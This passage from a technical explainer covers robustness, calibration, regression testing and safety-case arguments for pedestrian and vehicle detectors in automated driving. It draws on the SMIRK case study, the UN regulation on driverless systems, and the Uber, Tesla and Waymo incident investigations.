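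Choosing an architecture by a single robustness number can lead to a worse detector. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather mAP in bad weather, while the best YOLO detector kept 75%. But Faster R-CNN had a lower mAP in clear weather, and its average in bad weather was 0.45, compared with 0.51 for YOLO11m. Its calibration error was also more than ten times as high.

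### A worked example in two rounds

In this invented example, a detector finds 81% of pedestrians in fog, but the requirement is 92%. The car discards boxes with scores below 0.6. The calibration gap is the difference between the average score of the remaining boxes and the share of them that are correct.

| Measure | Limit | Original | Round 1: fog augmentation | Round 2: recalibration, new test images |
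|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, clear | at least 97% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Pedestrians found, fog | at least 92% | 81.0% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Pedestrians found, night | at least 94% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Calibration gap, clear | at most 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Calibration gap, fog | at most 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Calibration gap, night | at most 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

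In round 1, the team discovers that few training images show fog, adds artificial fog to a third of them and retrains the detector. On real recordings, it now finds enough pedestrians in fog. A team that repeated only the fog test would stop here. This team repeats the full set of tests and finds that the scores are now 8 to 10 percentage points too high in all three conditions.

In round 2, the team applies temperature scaling with T = 1.5, fitted on separate images from all three conditions. This corrects the scores, but a box whose score drops from 0.64 to 0.59 is now discarded by the car. If 2.5% of the pedestrians in fog depend on boxes that scored between 0.60 and 0.65, the share found drops to 91.6% and the detector fails the fog requirement again. Lowering the threshold to 0.57 restores those boxes. The team then repeats every test on new images, and the detector passes. With 2,000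 separate pedestrians in the fog test, the 94.0% result is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so it is still above the limit.

The new detector meets every requirement, but in clear weather it misses 2.4% of pedestrians, a third more than the original detector's 1.8%. If pedestrians are equally common in all weather, the new detector misses fewer overall only where fog makes up more than about 4.4% of driving. In a region with fog 1% of the time, switching to it raises the overall miss rate from 2.0% to 2.4%. It may be safer there to keep the original detector and not drive in fog.

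### Recalibration can fail too

A correction fitted in one condition may not work in another, so the team in the example used images from all three conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help on cloudy ones. The average calibration error of one group of models was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

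More flexible corrections can change the predictions themselves. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests several on models that label every pixel of a street scene. Under strong disturbance, one method, matrix scaling, changed the label of 8.1% of pixels. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 68.2% to 64.4%, and the calibration error rose from 0.087 to 0.110. A team that uses such a method has to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests as well as the calibration test.

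Improving robustness does not always worsen calibration. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) examines augmentation methods that blend training images. With one of these methods, a classifier had a calibration error of 20.76% on disturbed photographs. Adding a step that also trains the model for small worst-case shifts in the data reduced the error to 7.77%, while accuracy changed by a quarter of a percentage point. The photographs were small and showed single objects, so the method still needs to be tested on driving detectors.

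### Tuning to the test set

A team that tests every version on the same images gradually adapts its choices to those images, even if it never trains on them. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all find 92% of pedestrians on the road. On a test with 500 pedestrians, chance alone moves each result by about 1.2 points, and if the versions' errors are unrelated, the best result will be about 94.3%. The team picks that version and reports 94.3%, but the detector still finds only 92% on the road. Versions of one detector tend to make similar errors, which makes the overestimate smaller.

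Mohamed and Huang's work on real fog carries this risk. They tried several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, and compared the results on the roughly 170 test images. At the best rate, detectors first trained on artificial fog scored 0.001 to 0.012 above the real-fog baseline of 0.255. They used the same images to choose the rate and to measure the gain, so some of the gain may be luck.

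The usual protection is to keep two sets of images separate from the training data. The team uses a development set as often as it likes and a final test set only when it believes the model is finished. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, results on a fixed development set determine which version to keep and which scenarios to generate next. This is a sensible use, but after several rounds the failure rates on that set will tend to underestimate the true rates, so they can't serve as evidence of safety.

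If the model fails the final test and the team uses those failures to improve it, the test images become development data and the next final test needs new images. The team should also divide the data by recording, as Mohamed and Huang did, so that neighbouring frames are not split between the two sets. A large drop in performance from the development set to new images is a sign that the team has tuned the model to the development set.

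Fresh images are hardest to obtain for the conditions where they are most needed. Taylor and colleagues mention a public set of real foggy driving scenes with only 101 images. A team could use up such a set in a single round of improving and retesting the model.

### Old errors that return

Retraining changes all of a network's weights, so a new version can fail on images that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call this a negative flip. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) gives the usual measure:

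negative flip rate = (inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all inputs)

Average performance can conceal these flips. Suppose the old detector finds 9,400 of 10,000 pedestrians. One update finds 150 that the old detector missed but loses 50 that it found, while another gains 400 and loses 300. Both updated detectors find 9,500 pedestrians, but their negative flip rates are 0.5% and 3%. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a smaller example and notes that such regressions can occur even when overall performance improves.

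New errors can also disrupt software that uses the model's output, such as a tracker that engineers tuned to the old version's mistakes. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), new errors are most likely when an update adds classes, because the model then separates the old classes by smaller margins. Adding a class for people on electric scooters could therefore make a detector worse at recognising pedestrians.

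Software developers test every new version against a collection of past failures, and the same practice works for perception models. The regression set should contain every serious failure that the team has repaired, along with cases that the model must never get wrong. Passing it shows only that the model handles those particular images, which may by then be part of its training data, so the team also needs new recordings of the same situations.

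### A better average and a worse critical case

In Mahin and colleagues' results, the detector with the better average may be worse in a critical case. The larger detector, YOLO11m, had a higher average mAP in bad weather than the small YOLOv8n (0.51 compared with 0.44), but its average precision for trucks at night was lower (0.057 compared with 0.086). The night images contained only 22 trucks, and each detector found five of them. This is too little data to tell which detector is better at finding trucks at night, but enough to show that neither is good enough, which is not visible in the averages.

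Separate limits for each condition protect against this. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit for software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. The software's accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads. A model that is equally bad everywhere could meet this limit, so each condition also needs a minimum accuracy. Testing more conditions makes it more likely that a model fails one by chance, which is a reason to collect more test data but not to merge the conditions after seeing the results.

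### Revising the requirements alongside the model

Gauerhof argues that developers have to refine the requirements together with the model, because errors reveal what the specification left out. If a detector often misses crouching people and the ODD description does not mention posture, the team should add posture. The requirements then need a limit on how often the detector may miss crouching people, the dataset needs posture labels, and the tests need enough examples of crouching people.

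Such a change affects many documents at once. Because the network lacks traceability, Gauerhof proposes explicit links between requirements, data, tests and the safety argument. When a requirement changes, engineers can follow the links to find outdated labels or test results that no longer support a claim. She and her colleagues have also worked on partly automating this search, with a safety expert checking the consequences.

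When revising the model, a team may also be tempted to loosen the limit until the model passes. It can guard against this by deriving every new limit from the behaviour of the whole car, as it did with the original, rather than from what the detector can achieve. One legitimate reason for a looser limit, given by Burton, is that the car drives more slowly in certain weather. Comfortable braking takes about 17 metres at 30 km/h, compared with 48 metres at 50 km/h, so at the lower speed the detector can find pedestrians later without additional danger.

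Abbaspour and colleagues recommend comparing the risk measured in tests with the acceptable risk, and tightening the model's requirements if the measured risk is too high. In their example, the car requests a safe state whenever its confidence that it is inside the ODD drops below 0.80, and engineers might raise this threshold to 0.85. The higher threshold makes the car more cautious without improving the model, so engineers also have to measure the additional false alarms in the next round.

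### When to stop

The team should agree on a stopping rule before the first round. A reasonable rule is to stop when one unchanged version meets every limit in every condition on fresh test data, with a margin for sampling error, and the team has explained every serious regression. After any later change, even to a threshold, the team has to check again whether the model meets the rule.

Sometimes the model cannot reach this point. One sign is that each repair makes another condition fail. Burton regards the task as an optimisation whose goals may conflict, and there may be no solution that satisfies them all. Another sign is that improvements become smaller than the uncertainty of the tests.

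A team can also use the effect of more data to estimate how much it would need to reach its goal. When Mohamed and Huang increased their clear training set tenfold, to 270,000 images, the detector's mAP on clear images rose from 0.269 to 0.335. If every further tenfold increase added as much, a team that needed 0.50 would have to collect more than 80 million images. Collecting more data for this architecture would make little sense, though a different one might reach the goal with far fewer images.

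Burton expects that for many applications, developers will have to restrict what the model is required to do before they can make a convincing argument. They can exclude dense fog from the ODD, lower the maximum speed or accept that the function will often be unavailable. A narrower ODD helps only if the car can detect when it is leaving that ODD. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a car that locates itself on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the driver hands-off driving where the function is not safe.

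The ODD check therefore needs its own requirements and tests. Abbaspour and colleagues ask for at least 99% correct answers and at most one wrong answer in ten hours. At five checks a second, the first limit alone would permit 1,800 errors in that time, so the second limit is the stricter one. If the car cannot recognise the boundary reliably, or the remaining ODD is too small to be useful, the model is not suitable for the function.

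## What the results contribute to the safety case

Even when a model meets every limit on fresh test data, developers still have to show what this means for the car's safety. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Work on robustness and prediction certainty counts as safety work because it provides evidence for this argument. If a team could show by driving alone that the car almost never fails, it would have little need to measure either property.

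### The limit of direct testing

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the pedestrians it encounters. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n encounters without a miss, a team can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary lies at

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show a rate below one in 1,000, and about three million to show a rate below one in a million. A single miss among the three million raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

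A camera that takes 30 images a second records three million images in 28 hours, but neighbouring images show the same people, so they are not independent. If a test car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, three million separate encounters take 150,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, could finish in about two months. However, the result would apply only to the version of the model in those cars, so the count would start again after each retraining. If fog makes up 1% of driving, showing the same rate in fog would take 100 times as long.

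A team can reduce the testing effort by splitting the claim into two parts. If the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and a radar check catches all but one in 1,000 of those misses, the car overlooks at most one pedestrian in a million. Supporting the first figure takes 3,000 encounters without a miss. Supporting the second takes 3,000 misses, all caught by the radar, and a detector this good would need at least three million ordinary encounters to produce that many. The team therefore saves time only if it causes misses on purpose, for instance by deleting boxes from the detector's output. It then has to assume that the radar catches real misses as often as artificial ones, although a child between parked cars may be hard for both sensors to detect.

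### Four categories of evidence

Burton builds the safety argument from four categories of evidence:

1. Direct measurement of the failure rate on representative tests.
2. Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, including its robustness, the distribution of its errors and the conditions that trigger them.
3. Measures during operation, such as confidence estimates, out-of-distribution detection and comparison with other sensors. The evidence is the share of each kind of error that they catch.
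4. Measures during design, such as better training data, a different architecture or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).

Work on robustness and prediction certainty contributes to all four categories. When a robustness test in the second category reveals a weakness, the team changes the training data in the fourth and then has to repeat the measurements in the first two. The result may also change how much the checks in the third category have to catch. Burton considers no category convincing by itself. For example, a team that knows why a detector fails also knows where to test, and can then learn more from a test of a given size.

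Burton writes the combined argument as follows, slightly simplified:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

As in the requirements, E is a measured property of the model, VT is its target value, λ is the failure rate and AC is the acceptance criterion. OT is the share of errors related to each property that the run-time checks catch, and DC is the share they need to catch.

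The arrow with "ind" marks an inductive step, in which the facts on the left support the conclusion without proving it. A detector might find 94% of pedestrians in fog, give confidence scores within 0.03 of the true values and work with a radar that catches 90% of its misses. The team has to infer the whole system's failure rate on the road from these figures. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

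### What the inference assumes

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out four claims that have to hold before test results can support a claim about performance. Each can fail in a test of pedestrian detection in fog:

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The test can reveal the faults that matter | Everyone in the images is standing, so a weakness with crouching people stays hidden |
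| The test images represent the conditions of use | All the recordings come from one city in one winter |
| The measured value rises and falls with the required performance | Average precision improves because the detector finds more distant people on the pavement |
| The results extend to untested images, even where the causes of failure are unknown | A new type of headlight dazzles the camera in fog |

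They examined the first two claims with an experiment on a small network they had trained to find pedestrians. They identified ten internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of the body, then covered that half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Covering it reduced the share of pedestrians for whom the features were active from 80–85% to 5–25%. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this reliance on legs, and a test set with few half-hidden people might never expose it. The experiment measured activity inside the network, so it does not show how many pedestrians the network would miss when their lower halves are hidden. In one example, the network still found a woman whose lower half was covered.

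*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses the term assurance uncertainty for a lack of confidence that a safety argument is complete and valid. This differs from the model's uncertainty about a bounding box. A detector may correctly give a pedestrian a score of 0.99 while its developers have little idea how often it fails on the road. Assurance uncertainty includes the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in use.

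Burton and Herd distinguish four levels of uncertainty. The lowest two concern chance and statistical confidence. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth concerns whether developers understand the situation well enough to know what to measure. In the earlier example with 2,000 pedestrians in fog, testing on another 2,000 from the same streets would narrow the statistical margin from about one percentage point to 0.7. It would not show whether those streets were typical or whether the team had overlooked a condition as important as fog.

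More test data of the same kind therefore cannot close the whole gap. Burton and Herd recommend simplifying the task where possible. For instance, developers cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like, but they could require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. They could also restrict where the car drives. Methods exist for combining the doubts in an argument into one confidence figure, but Burton and Herd point out that these methods need reliable inputs, which are partly a matter of judgement.

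In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also trace the gaps in assurance to such uncertainties. In their view, these gaps prevent autonomous AI systems from achieving the same level of integrity as conventional safety-critical systems. They propose combining several extensions to current practice, which they say may partly reduce the gaps.

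### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes measures that reduce risk iteratively during design and operation, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide to safety in standards. The specification's clause on assurance arguments covers categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the finished argument. Another clause covers periodic re-evaluation while vehicles are in service.

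According to Hawkins, developers have to justify their detailed requirements for the model by showing that these either ensure the system meets the vehicle-level safety requirements or prevent or reduce insufficiencies. They also have to argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective. If the model does not fully meet a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, they have to tell the team responsible for the larger system.

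Because of that last duty, a failed robustness test has consequences outside the machine-learning team, such as a limit on how much fog the car may drive in. The stop-sign example goes through the process only once, but Hawkins expects a full development to be "highly iterative at each stage".

A related document, ISO/TS 5083, concerns automated driving systems and has an annex that applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

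Regulators also rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles among the vehicles it covers.

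UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems for the whole life of an automated driving system. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer that relies on artificial fog will therefore probably have to show that the results predict performance in real fog.

While the UN rules were being drafted, a co-chair of the responsible working group said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs session report. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft, describes the same preference for assurance over explicit performance metrics. The proposal combines virtual, track and real-world testing with a documented safety case. The UN also prepared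 a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which each participating country would implement through its own rules.

This approach avoids a fixed score that might suit one vehicle but not another. Manufacturers instead have to propose and defend their own limits for fog or calibration, so the protection depends on how well assessors can judge those limits.

### A complete safety case for pedestrian braking

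*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, by Markus Borg and colleagues, gives a complete example of such an argument. The safety case and software for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, are both public. The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) describe in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution monitor then rejects the detection if it looks unlike the training data. If the detection passes this check and satisfies some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground, the car brakes at full power.

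The ODD is very narrow. It covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. They require the system to perform as required in every situation within the ODD, and to identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. None of the four sets a numerical limit of its own. They do not cover fog or dirty sensors because the ODD excludes them. No requirement covers calibration either. The team used confidence scores only to choose a threshold, 0.448, that kept false positives low on the development images.

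The monitor compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around a detected object, then measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The team first gave it the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but objects took up too little of the image for the monitor to tell pedestrians from simple shapes. The team then tried three ways of cutting out the object and kept the best. Further tests showed that the monitor was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

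Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training, as well as cubes and pyramids. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
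| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives. Adding the monitor makes the system reject every cube and pyramid, but also miss far more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets all its requirements. However, the 3% limit they apply to sequences is looser than the original requirement. The complete system fails that requirement, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences.

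The monitor also performed unevenly across the pedestrian figures. It caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the construction worker. The share of images in which the system missed him rose from 0.1% to 3.8%, while for the businesswoman it stayed at about 0.1%. The monitor had been trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, so it may have rejected him because of how he was dressed. Under the robustness requirements, appearance should not matter, but they set no numerical limit, so this result could not count as a failure. The team's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range, but not the construction worker.

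The 3.8% figure could understate the effect in a moving car, because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it. A single false alarm early in the approach to a person could prevent the car from braking for them at all. Per-image miss counts do not show how often this happens.

To test the whole system, the team selected 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of conditions involving a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, and it also passed 25 variations with slightly different values. Even 50 successes in independent encounters drawn at random from the ODD would show only that the system fails to brake in less than about 6% of encounters. The images are similarly limited because they come from fewer than 2,000 simulated scenes with three people.

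Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator contains few objects that the detector could mistake for a pedestrian, so the false-positive results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a real road. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a much simpler one, and note that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

### Safety work or ordinary performance work

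Any company would add foggy images, correct confidence scores and test again to improve a detector, whether it was for a car or for sorting holiday photographs. Critics can fairly ask why this counts as safety work. Burton notes in a blog post for the University of York that poor performance can be a safety problem even when nothing is broken, but it does not follow that every improvement in performance improves safety.

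Safety work differs from ordinary model improvement in where the limits come from and what happens when the model misses them. Burton and Herd add a step to the usual cycle of training and testing, in which engineers work out which errors could violate a safety requirement and what causes them, then use the results to decide what to measure and improve next. Suppose one team raises a detector's mAP from 0.50 to 0.55, mostly by finding distant parked cars. Another raises the detection rate for pedestrians in the car's path in fog from 90% to 93%, where the vehicle's safety analysis requires 92%. Both teams may use the same training methods, but only the second can say which hazard it has reduced and whether the reduction is sufficient. Even the second team's work can hardly be called safety work if the company would release the car whatever the result.

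Burton accepts part of the criticism. He thinks machine-learning researchers have concentrated on optimising individual properties, and that it remains unclear whether their methods can lead to acceptable safety. He wants them to show that a method lowers the overall rate of safety-related failures as well as improving the property it targets. Studies that report only a better mAP or a smaller calibration error do not meet this standard. Their methods may still be useful, but a vehicle developer has to show that they reduce such failures.

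#### Can a component be safe?

Aravantinos and Schlicht are right to object that only a complete system can be safe, as SMIRK illustrates. Its hazard analysis assumes that a human driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but could not counteract sudden braking when no pedestrian is there. Accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms is therefore reasonable. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake, so the same model's 3.2% miss rate could be unacceptable.

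The safety case for a perception model can therefore claim only that the model meets the requirements of a particular vehicle under stated assumptions. The vehicle's safety case depends on that claim, but the claim does not transfer automatically to another vehicle. Hawkins's stop-sign detector started from a network used to drive an autonomous truck. Reusing the network saved training time, but the new vehicle still needed its own requirements, tests and argument.

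#### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

In two of the 25 SMIRK tests with pedestrians, the car hit the pedestrian even though it had detected them immediately, so a better detector would not have helped. In one of these tests, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 58 km/h, and braking hardly reduced its speed before the impact. Conversely, correcting some of the detector's errors would improve the model's score without preventing a collision. Many of its false positives were in fact children with badly fitting bounding boxes, and braking for them would have been the right response.

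Other studies show that disturbances which harm perception can also harm driving, but the connection appears loose. In the road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, errors on a recording predicted failures in the moving car only moderately well. In *RoboDriveVLM*, severe darkness nearly doubled the share of planned paths that led to a collision. Neither study tested whether making a model more robust reduces crashes on public roads, which is the claim a safety case needs. The evidence for prediction certainty is weaker still, because calibrated scores have no effect until the planner uses them.

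Even an improvement in perception may not lower the total risk. Burton and Herd note that greater confidence in a system could allow its developers to loosen restrictions on where it operates. If a detector's miss rate for pedestrians in fog halves, and the company then lets the car drive in fog four times as often, the car will miss twice as many pedestrians in fog. The safety case therefore has to estimate the risk using both the new miss rate and the new driving conditions, and compare it with the acceptable risk.

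## Watching both properties after the vehicle is on the road

A safety case covers one version of a vehicle in the conditions its developers tested, but both the vehicle and the conditions change once it is in service. These changes can go unnoticed. For example, if a perception model begins to miss more pedestrians, it outputs fewer bounding boxes, which looks the same in the data as an emptier street.

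### Why test results go out of date

Some of the changes happen on the street, where delivery robots and new kinds of scooter appear and contractors lay out construction sites in ways that no training image shows. A company may also expand into a foggier city, which raises the overall miss rate even though the detector is the same.

Sensors also age. Stones scratch camera covers, and vibration loosens mountings. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above the road estimates the distance to a stop sign from the point where its post meets the ground. If the camera tilts down by 0.2 degrees, a post 80 metres away appears to be 98 metres away. The detector may still draw a perfect box around the sign, so the error would not lower its average precision.

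Software updates can replace the model itself or alter something it depends on, such as the camera's exposure control.

### What to record

A car in service has no labelled images to compare its output with, but it can record signs of trouble:

| Signal | What a change may indicate | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reports an obstacle that the camera model does not | Missed objects or false radar echoes | Objects that both sensors miss |
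| Labels or boxes flicker between frames | Unfamiliar objects or a noisy sensor | A wrong label that stays the same |
| The model first detects objects at shorter distances | A dirty lens, fog or an ageing sensor | Objects it never detects |
| Average confidence scores drift | New surroundings or a changed camera | Errors made with the usual confidence |
| The fallback rate rises or falls | Unexpected conditions, or a threshold that no longer suits the scores | Errors about which the model is certain |

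Developers should store each signal with the software version, place, weather and age of the sensors. A drop in the average score from 0.88 to 0.84 in November may only reflect longer nights, and comparing night drives with earlier night drives would show whether it does.

Some alarms will be due to chance. Suppose a fleet normally records 20 disagreements between camera and radar per 100,000 kilometres in rain, then records 34 over the same distance. If disagreements occur independently, chance produces 34 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so the jump deserves attention. But a team that checks 225 combinations of conditions every week would see at least one jump this unlikely in nearly half of all weeks, even if nothing had changed.

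Cars cannot upload all their video, so developers usually have to choose which clips to keep. Clips around alarms are the most useful for finding causes, but developers need a random sample of ordinary driving just as much, because only that sample includes errors that triggered no alarm.

### Estimating errors without labels

The simplest way to estimate the number of errors is to use the confidence scores. If 10,000 boxes have an average score of 0.90 and the scores are calibrated, about 1,000 boxes are wrong. However, calibration is one of the properties that may have drifted, so this method can fail during the drift that developers need to detect.

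A second sensor provides a more independent estimate. Suppose the camera model finds 900 pedestrians in a month, the radar finds 800, and 760 people are found by both. The camera model found 95% of the pedestrians the radar found. If it also found 95% of all pedestrians, there were about 947 in total. The two sensors together found 940, so both missed about seven. This calculation assumes that the sensors miss people independently. If both missed 30 people between parked cars, the camera model's miss rate was 7.2%, not 5%.

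Software can also use later frames to check the model's earlier output. A pedestrian the model detects at 15 metres was probably visible at 40 metres too, so the software can go back through the recording and count the earlier misses. This check leaves out people the model never detected.

People therefore still have to label some images, and the choice of images matters. For example, monitors might flag 5,000 of a million frames. A team labels 500 flagged frames and finds errors in 100, then labels 500 unflagged frames and finds an error in one. Scaled up, this gives about 1,000 errors in the flagged frames and 1,990 in the unflagged ones. A team that labeled only flagged frames would miss two thirds of the estimated total. But the estimate of 1,990 is based on a single error, and the true number in the unflagged frames could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 11,000. The team needs to label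 many more unflagged frames before it can rely on the estimate.

### When to restrict, retrain or recall

Restricting the operational design domain (ODD) is the fastest response because it does not need a new model. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, did this after one of its cars encountered an impassable flooded road in April 2026. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. More training images of floods would therefore not have solved the problem. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

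Retraining makes sense when developers know the perception model is at fault and have the images to correct it. A recall is a formal declaration that vehicles have a safety defect, and the remedy can be a software update instead of a workshop visit.

Before release, developers should set the limits that trigger each response. They should not wait for statistical proof if a single event could have killed someone. Lifting a restriction requires more evidence than imposing it. For example, if cars had entered one in every 100 closed lanes they encountered, an updated fleet would have to encounter about 300 closed lanes without entering any to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

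### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019), Streetsblog (2019) and *Blind Spot*, a later summary, describe the last seconds:

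| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed the label several times and restarted her track each time |
| 1.5 | Treated her as a stationary obstacle partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Could no longer stop or swerve in time |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator |

A tracker estimates an object's speed from its successive positions. For example, a person who starts 5 metres to the side of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second is 3.6 metres away after one second, and the tracker can predict that she will reach the path in another 2.6 seconds. If her label changes at that moment and the software discards her earlier positions, it has only one position and can't estimate her speed. A planner that treats her as stationary then predicts that she will stay 3.6 metres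 from the path.

The car had detected her early enough to stop. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the NTSB's first findings, gives its speed as 43 mph (69 km/h). At that speed, a car travels about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop within 92 metres even with comfortable braking at 2 m/s².

The unstable labels were a perception failure. If the software had kept the pedestrian's past positions when her label changed, it could have predicted her path without classifying her. The requirements were also deficient, since the NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic behaviour, which left the operator as the last safeguard. Bus & Motorcoach News reports the NTSB's finding that the operator was looking towards her phone.

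These accounts describe the labels but not their confidence scores, so they do not show whether the scores were calibrated. But they show why developers should record label changes, since logs from earlier drives might have revealed the same unstable labels for other people who crossed outside a crosswalk.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a useful regression test, but it covers one known event and provides little evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

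### Tesla: warnings that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility degrades the cameras' performance.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 and published its preliminary findings in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) identifies nine crashes, which caused one death and one reported injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

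These findings involve both a lack of robustness, when the system fails to detect a vehicle in glare, and a failure of certainty at the level of the whole system, when it does not recognise that glare has made its output unreliable. The combination is especially dangerous because the driver has no reason to take over. At 100 km/h, a driver who receives an alert one second before impact has 28 metres left, which the car may cover before the driver can brake.

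The investigation also concerns human oversight. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain these changes and provide any studies of their effect on drivers. It has also asked Tesla to assess 15 public statements about the system, including one that it "can drive in whiteout conditions".

The findings do not show which step failed in each crash. The image may have contained too little information, the model may have missed a visible vehicle, or the tracker may have dropped it. It is also unclear how much Tesla's remedy would help. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA published its findings, it did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

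The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The latest step on the public record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with a deadline of 12 August. It asks for many of the measurements that a robustness test should produce:

- How far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions.
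- How many correct detections, false alarms and misses the visibility check produced, and at what threshold.
- How much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility and the alert.
- Whether updates to reduce unnecessary braking also changed the number of missed detections.

Tesla would struggle to argue that its visibility check works if it cannot answer these questions. Asking them does not imply that the answers are unfavourable.

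### Waymo: repeated entries into closed lanes

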